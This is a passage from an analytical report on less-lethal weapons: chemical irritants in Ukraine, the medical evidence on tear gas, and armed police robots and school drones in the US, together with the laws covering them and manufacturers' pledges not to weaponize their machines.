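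None of the three reports identifies who launched the grenades. A full OPCW inspection at the front would need a ceasefire and the support of both sides, which RUSI's *Chemical Weapons Use in Ukraine Tests Global Norms to Breaking Point* describes as all but impossible. Ukraine therefore investigated the September 2024 attack itself. It concluded that a Russian Mavic 3, a small commercial drone, had dropped a Russian-made RG-Vo grenade on a border post near the village of Illinka. *Ukraine Has Evidence of Russian Tear Gas Attacks. What Happens Next?* (Meanwhile in Ukraine, 2026) reports that the OPCW found the investigators' handling of evidence consistent with its own standards, which is not an endorsement of their conclusion. On 19 November 2026 Ukrainian prosecutors named a Russian colonel, Petr Popov, as a suspect. They allege that troops under his orders dropped at least seven chemical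 grenades in the area.

Russia denies using banned munitions and accuses Ukraine of using them. Its envoy claimed that the Ukrainian report relies on a fabricated post from a defunct Telegram channel, according to *Ukraine's own probe blames Russian troops for a 2024 tear-gas attack* (Vivdych, 2026). Russia's denial is hard to reconcile with the May 2023 claim of a Russian battalion commander, Vladislav Vodolazsky, that he had dropped chemical grenades on Ukrainian soldiers (University of Navarra, *The use of Riot Control Agents*). The evidence that Russian forces have used CS is strong, but it does not settle whether they have also used chloropicrin, a choking agent from the First World War, as the United States alleges.

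Ukraine (2026) told the OPCW in March that the drones deliver the gas "to force Ukrainian soldiers out of shelters". According to Reuters, Western intelligence services agreed and concluded that Russian troops then fired on the soldiers in the open. If so, CS is assisting lethal force in Ukraine as it did in Vietnam, but with cheap drones delivering it instead of helicopters. The count of 3,000 medical cases would then leave out the worst of the harm, because doctors would record a soldier who fled the gas and was shot as a gunshot casualty.

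Both armies were dropping explosives from small drones early in this war, before the OPCW confirmed any CS. Critics of less-lethal drones expect mild payloads to lead to deadly ones, but in this war the progression went the other way.

### What the medical reviews count

Doctors have mostly studied the gas itself, especially its use by police. *Health impacts of chemical irritants used for crowd control* (Haar, Iacopino and colleagues, 2017) pooled 31 studies from 11 countries, published between 1990 and 2015. Of 5,910 people who sought medical attention after exposure, 5,131 had injuries. Two died and 58 had permanent disabilities. About 9% of the injuries were severe, meaning that they needed professional care, compared with 27% of injuries from being struck by a canister.

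In this review, 28% of CS injuries were severe, compared with 6% of pepper-spray injuries, but these figures are not a reliable comparison of the two chemicals, and Haar and colleagues decline to make one. One study of calls to an American poison-control system supplied 5,261 of the 7,156 pepper-spray injuries, and people who phone for advice about stinging eyes are probably less badly hurt than people taken to hospital after a riot.

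*Lethal in Disguise 2* updates the review to February 2022. It adds 41 studies covering 119,113 exposed people, of whom 14 died and 19 had permanent disabilities. Severe injuries made up 4% of the total. Three large databases account for 88% of the people, so the lower share may reflect who was counted rather than any improvement in safety. The report gives two conflicting breakdowns of the deaths, but in both, nearly all the deaths were caused by canisters striking the head. Most of those victims were protesters in Iraq, apparently hit by dense, military-grade canisters fired straight at them.

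The ratio of 14 deaths to 119,113 people, about one in 8,500, is not the risk of dying from tear gas, because many of the deaths come from studies of particular violent protests, while most of the exposed people come from routine databases. Nobody knows how many people breathe the gas each year without seeing a doctor, or how many deaths from it go unreported in journals. Haar, who also led the later report, said the data could not yield a total number of deaths, according to the NCJA.

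The reviews also leave out deaths in stampedes. Haar and colleagues mention four disasters in Africa between 2001 and 2015 in which tear gas set off a panic and at least 89 people died, but their own count includes only two deaths. A drone could make this danger worse if its pilot released gas over the middle of a dense crowd, or between the crowd and the only exit.

Enclosed spaces are the other recurring danger. *Exposure to the Riot Control Agent CS and Potential Health Effects* (Dimitroglou, Rachiotis and Hadjichristodoulou, 2015) reviewed 35 studies and linked life-threatening and long-term effects to exposure in confined spaces. Even outdoors, the centre of the cloud from a single CS grenade can reach 2,000 to 5,000 milligrams per cubic metre. Someone who stayed there at that concentration would reach the lower estimate of the lethal exposure in 5 to 12 minutes. In the open, people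 run away and the cloud thins, whereas people in a cell or a bunker may have no way out.

### The case against a total ban

Defenders of irritants argue that without them, police would have to use batons and bullets against a violent crowd, and that gas lets officers break up a fight from a distance without exchanging blows with rioters. *Noxious effects of riot control agents on the ocular surface*, a review mostly about the eye injuries irritants cause, still describes them as a "non-lethal and non-confrontational alternative" for the authorities. Haar and colleagues also concede that irritants may have a limited role in crowd control. The police studies described earlier support the defenders on one point, since pepper spray injured a smaller share of people than batons, dogs or bare hands did.

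This is a good argument against banning irritants altogether, but a much weaker defence of how police use them. Haar and colleagues would allow irritants only against people who pose an imminent violent threat, or to disperse a protest where widespread violence endangers the public. In most of the situations they reviewed, the studies documented neither condition. Where neither existed, police might have waited, talked or arrested a few people instead, and the gas would have added to the force used. Governments could also forbid the most dangerous practices, such as firing canisters at people's heads or gassing closed rooms, and still leave officers something milder than a gun.

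Vietnam, Moscow, Gaza and Ukraine are good evidence that chemical agents can assist killing and that an official promise of restraint may not last. They don't make a case for a total ban either, because they don't show how often such agents assist killing. The four cases are famous because many people died or because a government seemed to break its word. According to media reports, police used tear gas at protests more than 312 times in 2013 alone. Suppose that 300 of those uses had replaced baton charges and 12 had helped police to shoot people. Historians would write about the 12, and a reader who knew only their books would conclude that tear gas usually assists killing.

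Defenders have no better figures on how often gas has prevented a shooting, since an incident that causes only sore eyes seldom leads to an inquiry. Drones could make such incidents easier to study, because they can film every release and record its time and position. If police published those records with their records of gunfire and injuries, researchers could check whether officers shot fewer people where they had dropped gas first.

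## Armed robots and drones in police and school use

North Dakota's 2015 law lets police put Tasers and pepper spray on drones, but eleven years later there seems to be no public report of any agency in the state doing so. When EFF warned in June 2026 that armed police drones were emerging, none of its examples were from North Dakota.

No department seems to have tried arming its machines with mild weapons, which counts against the idea that permission alone leads police to arm them. It also means that this case does not test whether mild weapons lead to deadlier ones. A 2018 federal rule may have deterred some departments, although they had three years to act before it.

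### Dallas and San Francisco

In July 2016, Dallas police became the first to kill a suspect with a robot when they used one to blow up a gunman, according to *San Francisco police approved to deploy 'killer robots'* (Har and Lauer, 2022). An operator controlled the robot, and police relied on the general law on deadly force, not on a rule about armed robots. Dallas was still the only American case when San Francisco considered police use of such robots in 2022, the ACLU of Florida noted.

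The first draft of San Francisco's policy did not mention using robots for deadly force. Aaron Peskin, a city supervisor, added a sentence forbidding police to use robots for force against anyone. The police replaced it with one allowing them to use robots for deadly force when lives were in imminent danger and no other option was as good. Peskin accepted the change because lethal force might sometimes be the only option.

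EFF (2022) objected that this limit applied only to the moment of killing. The draft let police bring robots to any arrest or search under a warrant, so armed robots could have become a routine sight even if they never fired. The supervisors approved the policy on 29 November and reversed themselves about a week later. Governing reports that after the protests, the city banned robots from using lethal force. Oakland's police had proposed a similar policy that October and dropped it within a week.

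San Francisco's ban covers less than Peskin's sentence does, and EFF considers it inadequate because it leaves out less-lethal force. North Dakota's bill had also narrowed, from a ban on all weapons to a ban on lethal ones, but legislators there chose to permit less-lethal weapons. In San Francisco, the argument was about killing, and less-lethal weapons received little attention.

### How the school drones work

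The largest American program of less-lethal drones is in schools. An Austin startup called Campus Guardian Angel, also known as Mithril Defense, makes the drones and employs their pilots. Its founder, Justin Marston, got the idea from the cheap drones that Russian and Ukrainian forces use to attack each other, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Schools are adding pepper-spraying drones to help combat active shooters* (2026). Marston thought a non-lethal version might have saved lives in Uvalde, Texas, where a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers in 2022. Axon stopped work on a Taser drone for schools that year, after most of its ethics board resigned.

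A teacher raises an alert with a panic button or an app. Staff in Austin talk to the teacher and watch the school's camera feeds, overlaid on a three-dimensional model of the building. Pilots then launch drones from boxes in the school and fly them towards the attacker. The company aims to launch within five seconds, reach the attacker within 15 and stop the attack within a minute. Many of the pilots are professional drone racers, and their colleagues include former police officers, a paramedic and a retired Navy SEAL.

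The staff decide moment by moment whether to use lights and sirens, spray pepper gel or ram the attacker, according to The Colorado Sun (2026). These are therefore remote-controlled weapons, but the people using force are company employees who may be 1,000 miles away.

Ramming is probably the most dangerous of these options. The drones weigh 2.5 pounds (1.13 kg) and can hit a person at 60 mph (26.8 metres a second), so the energy of the impact is

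½ × 1.13 × 26.8² ≈ 410 joules.

That is more than three times the energy of a baseball thrown at 90 mph. A drone spreads the blow over a larger area, and its plastic frame may break, so the comparison cannot predict injuries. But a hit on the head could be serious. "You probably don't die," Marston told The Colorado Sun. FOX 5 Atlanta's *Georgia high schools to test 'less-lethal' drones to confront active shooters* quotes Marston as saying that pilots will ram attackers at speed if pepper spray does not stop them.

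### Where the drones are, and who pays

| State | Schools | Funding |
|---|---|---|
| Florida | Deltona, Boyd H. Anderson and Godby high schools | $557,000 from the state, then $564,500 for 2026–27 |
| Georgia | Five high schools | About $500,000 from the state |
| Colorado | John Adams Academy, a new charter school | About $200,000, reportedly private |

Florida's program began with the Florida Senate's *Campus Guardian Angel Program* (2025), a funding request for a system "designed to stop school shooters immediately". The state chose three school districts that November, according to the Florida Department of Education's *Guardian Angel Drone Pilot Program Launches in Three Florida School Districts* (2025).

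All three Florida schools were expected to have working systems by the end of March 2026, according to the Texas Tribune's *Photos*, but workers were still finishing the installation in August. Deltona, the first school to get the drones, has 13 boxes of three drones each. They cover places such as the cafeteria, gym and auditorium but not the whole school, according to WTXL's *Thousands of Florida students head back to school with drones on campus*.

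Florida banned armed police drones in 2017. That ban could apply to the school drones, depending on whether pepper gel makes a drone "armed" and whether the ban covers a private company as well as the police.

Not every school has accepted the offer. WSB-TV reported that Georgia's first list included Forsyth Central High School, whose district discussed the drones but did not commit to them. The state chose Troup County High School instead. WABE's *5 Georgia high schools to begin testing drones to stop mass shootings* says the selected schools could still decline to take part. In Texas the company demonstrated the drones at a school in Boerne, but the district has not signed a contract. KOAA reported that the Colorado school went ahead even though the county did not vote on $200,000 in security funding for it.

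### The evidence for the school drones

Nobody has used the drones against a real attacker. The company's evidence comes from simulations, drills with police and demonstrations on dummies. In the virtual-reality experiment described earlier, most of the benefit came from smoke, which the company does not list among the drones' features.

Supporters can still make a reasonable case. Marston says that most school shootings are over within 120 seconds, while police usually need minutes to arrive. A gunman ducking away from a drone may shoot fewer people even if the drone doesn't incapacitate him. Deltona's school deputy also expects the drone's video to show where the attacker is. Police may lawfully shoot someone who is killing students, so a drone that stopped the attack would replace more dangerous force.

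To evaluate the drones, Florida will count violent incidents at the schools, measure response times and ask students, parents and staff whether they feel safer. The University of Florida is studying how much faster drones reach a shooter than officers do, according to News4JAX's *Florida approves $564K for school‑safety drone program; state spending tops $1M* (2026). These evaluations will not settle whether the drones can stop a shooter, because a drone may arrive first and still fail to do so.

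Real attacks are too rare for a small pilot to show whether drones stop them. *Drones to Stop School Shootings* (Blad, 2026) cites Education Week's count of 13 school shootings with injuries or deaths in roughly the first 20 weeks of 2026. That pace would mean about 34 a year among roughly 100,000 public schools. At that rate, nine average schools would together have one shooting about every 330 years on average, or one every 33 years if their risk were ten times higher. A staged trial with unarmed role-players could give an answer much sooner, especially if the person playing the gunman were free to hide, close doors and learn how the drones behave.

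The Volusia Sheriff's Office, whose county includes Deltona, said the pilot's results would help the state decide whether to expand the program. Florida's lawmakers approved the second year's money before there were any results. Some of that money may go to three more districts. On 14 October, *Could drones stop a school shooter?* (Roebuck, 2026) still described reaching an attacker within 15 seconds as an aim. Neither the state nor the company appears to have published results this autumn.

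### Objections to the school drones

Several critics doubt that the drones would reach the right person. Michael Dorn, a school safety consultant quoted by Blad, points out that gunmen move quickly and that many teachers may press their buttons at once, which makes the attacker harder to find. The drones cannot open doors, and although they can break a window, they cannot break one coated in ballistic film. A lockdown that protects children could therefore also keep the drones away from a gunman inside a classroom, which is where the Uvalde gunman was. Deltona has put some of its boxes in classrooms, but this helps only if the gunman enters one of those rooms.

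Curtis Lavarello of the School Safety Advocacy Council, a consultancy, worries that a drone pilot may hit a fleeing student or mistake a police officer for the gunman. EFF adds that a gunman who shoots at a drone may hit people behind it.

False alarms make such mistakes more likely. The company asks school police officers to confirm a threat, and its staff listen to how the teacher sounds. Its tactical director told The Colorado Sun that a frantic, screaming caller is a strong sign of a real attack. But a teacher who has mistaken a slammed door for a gunshot may be just as frantic. A five-second launch also leaves little time to check properly.

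Other critics would spend the money on something else. Jaclyn Corin, who survived the 2018 school shooting in Parkland, Florida, prefers policies that prevent gun violence. At the company's price of about $8 per student a month, a school with 1,700 students would pay about $13,600 a month. I find the objection to this spending stronger than the claim that the drones could never work, because school shootings are rare, and a lock or a better lockdown drill costs little and still helps if a pilot's connection fails.

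### The New Orleans manual

New Orleans came close to allowing armed police drones in June 2026. The city's February 2024 police manual banned all weapons on drones. A version dated 21 June 2026 allowed them with the police superintendent's written approval, according to 404 Media's *New Orleans Cops Published Policy Document Allowing Weaponized Drones*. Three days later, the city council voted 4–3 to spend $250,000 on expanding the drone program, after police said the drones would be unarmed.

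Eye on Surveillance, a local activist group, noticed the new wording on the police website and began calling council members. The manual disappeared on 30 June. Its replacement, dated 1 July, again bans weapons and adds a ban on hazardous materials. No drone carried a weapon at any stage. The department says it will not arm its drones and that the June text was a draft for review.

Someone wrote the permission and put it online, even if the department is telling the truth about the draft. The permission covered "weapons" in general, so it did not depend on a less-lethal label. One official's signature would have been enough to arm a drone with any weapon, at least under the department's own rules. The supplier, Skydio, had just dropped its public opposition to armed drones.

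### The federal "dangerous weapon" rule

Section 363 of the FAA Reauthorization Act of 2018 forbids flying a drone armed with a "dangerous weapon" without authorization from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The law uses the federal criminal code's definition of a dangerous weapon, which covers anything used to cause, or readily capable of causing, death or serious bodily injury.

The definition depends on what a device can do, so calling a weapon "less-lethal" does not exempt it. A gun or a bomb clearly fits. Pepper spray normally does not cause serious injury, so a police department could argue that a pepper-spray drone is legal without the FAA's permission. A Taser is harder to classify because its shocks rarely kill, but the resulting falls can be serious. A drone built to ram people may even fit the definition better than one that only sprays them.

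Matthew Guariglia, a policy analyst at EFF, told 404 Media that it was hard to see how police could legally arm drones. Senator Jim Justice of West Virginia has introduced a bill that would make it easier. According to his office, it would set up an FAA pilot program for police drones carrying "non-lethal" weapons such as Tasers, with a streamlined approval process for SWAT teams. The bill would be less useful if the present rule clearly allowed Taser drones, though its sponsors may simply want certainty.

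The rule does not cover ground robots, so it would not have applied in Dallas. The FAA also generally does not regulate flights inside buildings, so the rule probably does not cover the school drones while they stay indoors. Guariglia fears that exemptions will weaken the rule further, as they have weakened the requirement that pilots keep a drone in sight.

### Which bills cover less-lethal weapons

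| Measure | Covers less-lethal weapons? | Applies to police? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| North Dakota law, 2015 | No | Yes | In force |
| New York City bill, 2021 | Yes | Yes | Proposed |
| San Francisco policy, 2022 | No | Yes | In force |
| California bill, 2024 | Yes, on the governor's reading | Yes | Vetoed |
| New York State bill | Yes | No | Proposed |
| Massachusetts bill, 2026 | Yes | Yes, with narrow exceptions | Passed the House |

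By 2017 Maine, Nevada, North Carolina, Oregon, Vermont, Virginia and Wisconsin had also barred police from using armed drones. The newer bills cover ground robots too, and differ mainly in how they treat police. The New York State bill would stop private citizens from arming robots, including with stun guns and chemical agents, but exempts police, according to Popular Science's *New York law would ban civilians from weaponizing robots*. A proposed Montana bill would apply to both police and private citizens.

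The New York City bill was fifteen lines long and applied to the city's police. It banned any robot "armed with any weapon" (Wood, *A New York City Councilmember has proposed the first bill*) and any use of a robot in a way substantially likely to cause death (Human Rights Watch, *Don't Arm Robots in Policing*, 2021). The second ban might cover a robot that runs someone over, since a robot can hurt people without carrying anything the law would call a weapon.

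California's legislature passed a ban on weaponized robots without exempting police, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. DroneXL (2024) quotes his reason, that police sometimes use robots "to deploy less-lethal force" against armed people who have barricaded themselves in. Newsom could have asked for an exception for such robots. Instead, his argument about less-lethal weapons helped defeat limits on lethal ones too, which is close to what critics of the less-lethal label predict.

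The Massachusetts House of Representatives' *An Act relative to civil rights and technology* (2026) goes furthest in restricting armed robots. It would ban them, and it counts irritants and impact projectiles as weapons. Police could still use an armed robot to dispose of explosives, or to destroy property when someone faces an imminent threat of death or serious injury, but not to shock or spray a person. They would have to record each use, and the state would publish the records every year. A first offence under the ban would carry at least 18 months in prison.

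Mithril's pepper-spray drones would probably be illegal under the Massachusetts bill, since its waivers cover teaching and research but not school security. A drone that only rammed people might not be covered, because the bill prohibits machines "equipped or mounted with a weapon". The House passed the bill 155 to 1, and in July it was in a Senate committee, according to Mintz's *Massachusetts Advances Framework for Responsible Use of Robotics* (2026). An earlier version failed in the previous session.

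In June 2026, EFF asked lawmakers to close such gaps with rules that cover both drones and ground robots, forbid them from causing any bodily harm, including by collision, and stop cities from buying armed ones. *Four Things a Bill Prohibiting Weaponized Police Drones and Robots Must Do* (Guariglia, 2026) renewed the call for legislation on 30 November, after the UN talks on autonomous weapons. Guariglia writes that no laws protect Americans from armed police drones and robots, which is true of many places but not of the states that ban armed police drones.

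The Policing Project's *Police Robots*, a framework for legislators, police departments and manufacturers, starts from the view that robots can improve public safety. It treats force and weapons separately from searches and surveillance, and recommends democratic oversight of both. A city could use it to approve a camera drone but not pepper spray on the same aircraft. EFF's proposed ban on force would also allow the camera drone, but it would prevent a city from approving less-lethal force in an emergency.

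### Israel and India

The tear-gas drones in Israel and India, described in the section on chemical agents, are the clearest foreign cases because pilots have used them on real crowds. Israel had attack drones decades before its forces dropped gas from the air, so the gas did not lead to the deadlier machines. India's case is too recent to show whether police who start with gas will later want something stronger.

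### Weighing the gateway claim

These cases best support the claim that a less-lethal label makes armed machines easier to adopt. San Francisco and Florida both considered machines for emergencies in which an attacker might kill people before officers could stop him. San Francisco permitted lethal robots for only about a week, while Florida's pepper-spray drones received a second year of funding without results from the first. The two places differ politically, and fear of school shootings might have won support for almost any promising device. But supporters also use the label to ask for lighter rules. In May 2026, for example, a committee of the US House of Representatives urged the Justice Department to let schools spend some federal safety grants on "non-lethal drone systems", although those grants normally exclude drones.

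Paying for a second year of the drones is not justified without evidence that they work, even if pepper spray deserves lighter rules than a bomb. The "less-lethal" label also does not always win support. Public opposition helped stop Axon's Taser drone, and nearly every member of the Massachusetts House voted for a bill that treats irritants as weapons.

The cases offer little evidence on whether the machines lead to more use of force. Mithril already intends its drones for more than shootings. Marston told The Philadelphia Inquirer that they would not break up a schoolyard fight but could respond if a student pulled a knife. Staff can sometimes talk such a student down, and a drone that arrives within 15 seconds may leave them little time to try. Records from California would be more useful, because police there already use robots for less-lethal force, according to Newsom's veto statement.

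None of the American cases shows a department replacing a less-lethal payload with a lethal one. Dallas police put explosives on an unarmed robot, and the school drones are a milder version of weapons already used in Ukraine. People also still control the machines. Mithril advertises the skill of its pilots, but it had only five from the racing circuit in May 2026 and hopes to serve thousands of schools. A small team can cover many schools if attacks are rare, but several false alarms at once would be harder to handle and would give the company a reason to automate some of the flying.

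Oakland, San Francisco and New Orleans all backed down within days of public attention, which is good evidence that one permission doesn't inevitably lead to the next. But these cities withdrew only written plans and permissions, not armed robots already in use. Florida could be a harder test because, if the evaluation goes badly, lawmakers will have to decide whether to remove drones that they have already paid for and that parents may believe are protecting their children.

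## Robot and drone makers' promises not to arm their machines

In states that have not banned armed police drones, a manufacturer's refusal can be the main obstacle for a department that wants one. Axon, which makes the Taser, had agreed to consult an ethics board before announcing a product such as a Taser drone, but in 2022 it announced one over the board's objections. The same year, Boston Dynamics and five other robot makers pledged not to weaponize their general-purpose machines. Skydio, a leading supplier of drones to American police, promised in 2020 not to put weapons on its drones, but its chief executive backed away from that promise in June 2026.

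### The Taser drone and Axon's ethics board

Axon created its ethics board to advise it on civil rights and AI in policing. The members had no veto, but according to The Markup's *Axon’s Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (2023), their work led Axon to ban facial recognition on its body cameras. In 2021 the company told the board about ION, a Taser that police could attach to a drone or robot.

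*Axon's Project ION* (Friedman, Abd-Almageed and colleagues, 2023) gives the fullest account of the year of debate that followed. Its authors include the nine members who later resigned, one of whom worked for EFF, which wants to ban all armed police robots. The paper still sets out the arguments for the drone at length.

The board reviewed only the use it found most persuasive, which was confronting an armed person whom officers could not safely approach. A Taser 7 cartridge reaches at most 25 feet, and officers usually have to be closer to hit reliably, so they may use guns instead.

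Before voting, the members designed the safest pilot program they could. Its main conditions were:

- Axon would never fit a gun or any other weapon designed to kill.
- A person would decide on each shot. An operator could not give a standing order, such as to fire at anyone holding a gun.
- The Taser would stay locked until a supervisor confirmed that the shot complied with the rules.
- Local lawmakers would have to authorize the drone first. One member thought an internal police policy was enough.
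- The operator would have to be at the scene and, unless it was too dangerous, able to see both the drone and the person.
- The public would get information and video from each incident.
- Axon would vet buyers and disable the weapon if they misused it, which might mean selling it as a service.

As long as Axon kept to the first two conditions, it could not have replaced the Taser with a lethal weapon or the operator with software, the two changes that critics fear. The board still voted 8–4 against the pilot.

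The four supporters pointed out that American police shoot and kill more than 1,000 people a year. They thought a drone could prevent many of these deaths and that the safeguards made a trial in a few cities acceptable.

The majority took that benefit seriously but doubted that police would follow the safeguards. A policy works only if supervisors enforce it, and American courts often shield officers from lawsuits, as they did in the *Armstrong* case. Even when officers lose, they almost never pay the damages themselves. The country has about 18,000 police agencies, and a successful pilot in a well-run one could lead to sales to many others. Vetting an agency reveals little about its individual officers. Friedman and colleagues cite a study which found that, in an average year, Florida police agencies employed almost 1,100 officers who had previously been fired from a police department.

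The two sides partly disagreed about what a pilot could prove. A trial in a few carefully chosen cities might have shown whether the drone worked and whether officers used it instead of their guns, but not what a badly run department would do with it.

The members also asked whether Tasers increase police use of force, and Axon paid for a review of the research. The reviewer found only three studies that could show cause and effect (the Chicago, London and American training studies described earlier), and their results were mixed. Some members wanted a separate decision for each country, since police in England and Wales had killed three people in the latest year of data and a Taser drone would have few shootings to replace there.

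The board warned in its list of possible harms that ION could "normalize the use of weaponized drones by law enforcement" and so speed up the move to deadlier weapons. Its members knew more about the company's plans than most critics did, but they presented this as a risk and offered no evidence that it would happen.

### The announcement after Uvalde

On 2 June 2022, less than three weeks after the vote, Axon announced that it would develop Taser drones to stop school shootings. The board had not yet explained its decision to the company. It had only briefly discussed using the drones in schools and had designed no safeguards for that use.

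Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, shared a video of the idea, which Fortune (2022) describes. The drones would be kept in school ceilings, inside cases resembling smoke detectors. When a teacher pressed a panic button, a trained pilot would fly one to the attacker. Smith argued that the only workable answer to a mass shooter at present was "another person with a gun", as Police Magazine reported. An authorized operator would take legal and moral responsibility for any force. Axon planned to have the system finished in 2024. Smith also estimated that 50 to 100 drones would cost as much as one armed guard, according to *Ethics Team Scuttles Taser Drone*.

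The case for substitution is strong in principle, as it is for the later pepper-spray drones. The board members objected on practical grounds that mass shooters often wear body armour, which can defeat a Taser, and that the drones could not get through closed doors. Axon later suggested cutting openings in all the doors. The plan also relied on camera networks inside the schools, and several members feared that staff would use the cameras to punish students for minor offences.

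Smith called the drone "non-lethal" and presented the announcement as the start of a public discussion. But Axon had promised to consult the board first, and it told the members only shortly before going public. Barry Friedman, who chaired the board, told The Markup, "I begged Rick not to go public". Nine of the twelve members resigned, writing that they had "lost faith in Axon’s ability to be a responsible partner". Only eight had voted against the pilot, so at least one member who had voted for it also resigned.

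In a statement dated 5 June, three days after the announcement, Axon said it was pausing the project. Friedman and colleagues attribute the pause to the resignations, while EFF credits a national backlash. These causes are hard to separate because the resignations gave the press and public a reason to object. Axon had not promised to abandon the drone, though some reports called it cancelled. Later that year, Smith was talking to teachers and policymakers, hoping to make armed drones more acceptable.

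### Axon's drone business in 2026

Axon has since moved further into drones and robots. It bought Sky-Hero, a maker of small tactical machines, and began selling them to American police (McNabb 2025, *Axon Brings Sky-Hero Tactical Robotics Suite to U.S. Public Safety Agencies*). In November 2026 it announced a $1.2 billion investment in Skydio, after the two companies decided against a full acquisition (Page 2026, *Axon invests $1.2B in Skydio after companies reject acquisition*). The deal makes Axon the exclusive distributor of Skydio drones to police in the United States and Canada (Roebuck 2026, *Axon to become exclusive distributor of Skydio drones to police*).

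Axon, which paused work on a Taser drone, now has a large stake in a company that no longer promises to keep weapons off its aircraft. This does not mean that a Taser drone is coming, but Axon would need fewer new parts and partners to build one than it did in 2022. This is how critics expect a machine bought for one purpose to make another easier to pursue.

Axon's *Innovating Responsibly* says "Axon does not create intentionally lethal weapons", and its *2025 Annual Report* (2026) describes a future in which bullets are obsolete. A Taser drone would be compatible with both statements. Robotics Press' *Axon*, a profile on a little-known website, claims that the company took a stake in Odd Systems, a Ukrainian maker of AI strike drones, in 2026. The claim needs better confirmation, but if it is true, Axon is investing in lethal drones while not making them itself.

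### What the 2022 open letter covers

Boston Dynamics led the group behind ANYbotics' open letter *General Purpose Robots Should Not Be Weaponized*, which Agility Robotics, Clearpath Robotics, Open Robotics and Unitree Robotics also signed. People had been posting videos of robots with home-made weapon mounts, and The Robot Report noted that the signatories had made some of those robots. The companies feared that armed robots would hurt people and make the public distrust robots in general.

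The six companies promised not to weaponize their "advanced-mobility general-purpose robots" or the software behind them, and not to help others do so. They also said they would review customers' plans "when possible" and look into technical features that might prevent misuse. Axon and Skydio did not sign. The pledge covered only general-purpose robots, so a signatory could arguably still build a machine designed to carry a weapon.

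The pledge seems to cover less-lethal weapons. The letter does not define "weapon", but it does not limit the promise to lethal ones, and it expresses concern about people using robots to threaten or intimidate others as well as to harm them. On an ordinary reading, a signatory would break the pledge by helping a police department mount a Taser or pepper spray on a robot dog.

The exception for governments makes this less certain. The signatories were "not taking issue with existing technologies" that states use to defend themselves and enforce their laws. They probably meant only that they were not criticizing the armed machines that armies and police already had. Those would include bomb-disposal robots like the one in Dallas and the robots that California police use for less-lethal force. But a company could try to read the exception more broadly, as permission to keep selling such equipment.

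Boston Dynamics has a stronger rule in its sales contracts, which forbid customers to use its products as weapons or "to harm or intimidate any person or animal", according to the company's *An Ethical Approach to Mobile Robots in Our Communities*. The rule clearly covers pepper spray and also ramming, which some of the state bills may miss. Because the rule is part of a contract, the company can act against a customer who breaks it, whereas outsiders can only complain if a signatory breaks the letter.

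It is unclear whether all six companies have kept the pledge. The letter created no body to check compliance, and there seems to be no public audit. A breach would be obvious if a company advertised an armed robot, but much less obvious if its engineers quietly helped a customer fit a weapon. The maker would not be in breach if a customer armed a robot without its help.

### Skydio's pledge and its reversal

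In July 2020 Skydio promised, "We will not put weapons on our drones", and said it would also oppose fully autonomous lethal weapons. The company was then selling drones to consumers and starting to work with the military and police. Hollister, in *Skydio says it's not pivoting away from consumer drones*, reported the promise as a refusal to weaponize the company's self-flying technology. Both commitments still appear in the principles on Skydio's website.

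In 2025, American soldiers in Germany dropped live grenades from a Skydio X10D drone using a release mechanism they had 3D-printed, according to DroneXL's *Skydio CEO Walks Back A No-Weapons Promise On Decoder* (2026). Some Skydio employees thought the company should stop the Army's experiments, but it did not.

Skydio's chief executive, Adam Bry, told Nilay Patel of The Verge in a June 2026 interview that the company had "gotten some things wrong" by leading people to believe that it would keep the military from arming its drones (*Skydio CEO Adam Bry on why Silicon Valley shouldn’t draw red lines*). He argued that soldiers should decide which tools to use because they risk their lives and answer to elected leaders.

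DroneXL considers the grenade tests exactly what Skydio had said it would not do. Read literally, Skydio's promise was only that it would not put weapons on its drones itself, and soldiers attached the grenades. The open letter is stricter because its signatories also promised not to support others in doing so. Bry did not rely on the literal wording to defend Skydio, and conceded that people had reasonably understood the promise more broadly. Bry also did not withdraw the company's opposition to fully autonomous lethal weapons. The tests did not violate that position, since a person released the grenades.

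Skydio's market had changed greatly by then. The company had stopped selling consumer drones to concentrate on businesses and public agencies, as Bry announced in *Skydio to Sunset Consumer Drone Offerings*. In March 2026, the Army agreed to pay Skydio more than $52 million for over 2,500 X10Ds, or about $20,000 each. DroneXL's *Tucson Launches 911 Drones Modeled to Beat Officers 91% of the Time* calls this the Army's largest purchase of small drones from a single company. American regulators had also blocked new models from DJI, a Chinese company and Skydio's main competitor. DroneXL's *Skydio’s Adam Bry Says DJI Tried To Buy The Company In 2014* (2026) puts Skydio's value at $4.4 billion.

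The timing only partly supports the conclusion that military money ended the pledge. The Army placed its record order while the promise was still on the website and before Bry disowned it, so the pledge had not stopped the sale. Bry also said that defense, though growing quickly, was a shrinking share of the business. Skydio may have abandoned the pledge because a customer wanted to experiment with weapons and enforcing it might have damaged a valuable relationship.

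### Who could enforce the promises, and who wanted them broken

No outsider could force any of these companies to keep its promise. Axon's board came closest, because its members were well known and could resign together and explain why. Most also had jobs elsewhere, so they had less to lose by leaving than an employee would. Skydio's staff could object to the grenade tests, but resigning would have put their livelihoods at risk. A board can use this power only once, and Axon's disbanded soon after the resignations, so its members could not advise on the later purchases.

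By breaking the promise, Axon lost its board and at least delayed its product. EFF and the drone press criticized Skydio's reversal, but less than five months later Axon announced an investment more than 20 times the size of the Army's order. There is no sign that the reversal led police departments to stop buying Skydio's drones.

The companies also faced different demands from customers. The Army wanted to try weapons on Skydio's drones. The ethics board describes Axon itself as pushing for ION and mentions no police department that asked for it, which probably made the project easier to pause. The open letter's signatories mostly wanted to sell robots for workplaces and homes, where a reputation for weapons would hurt business, so their pledge protected their sales as well as the public. I expect such a promise to last only while it protects sales. If armies or police became the main buyers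 of walking robots, the signatories would face the same pressure as Skydio.

One company's restraint also does not keep similar products off the market. Axon's ethics board had worried that launching ION would encourage competitors to sell armed drones with fewer safeguards. Axon paused the project, but a startup still put pepper-spray drones in schools.

### Whether companies or elected governments should set the limits

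Bry's main practical argument is that a ban on weapons causes what economists call adverse selection, driving away the customers a company would prefer and leaving the others. The US military has lawyers and will probably obey the ban, perhaps by not buying the drone, while terrorists and hostile armies will ignore it. Bry concludes that only the responsible side loses the weapon.

This objection to relying on terms of service is fair in war but weaker for policing, because a police department that obeys a ban can still fly unarmed drones and has no enemy army to keep up with. Patel raised the further difficulty that a company can decline to build a weapon as well as forbid customers to add one. Refusing to design a grenade dropper does not help terrorists, although the soldiers' 3D-printed version shows that such a refusal may not stop a determined customer either.

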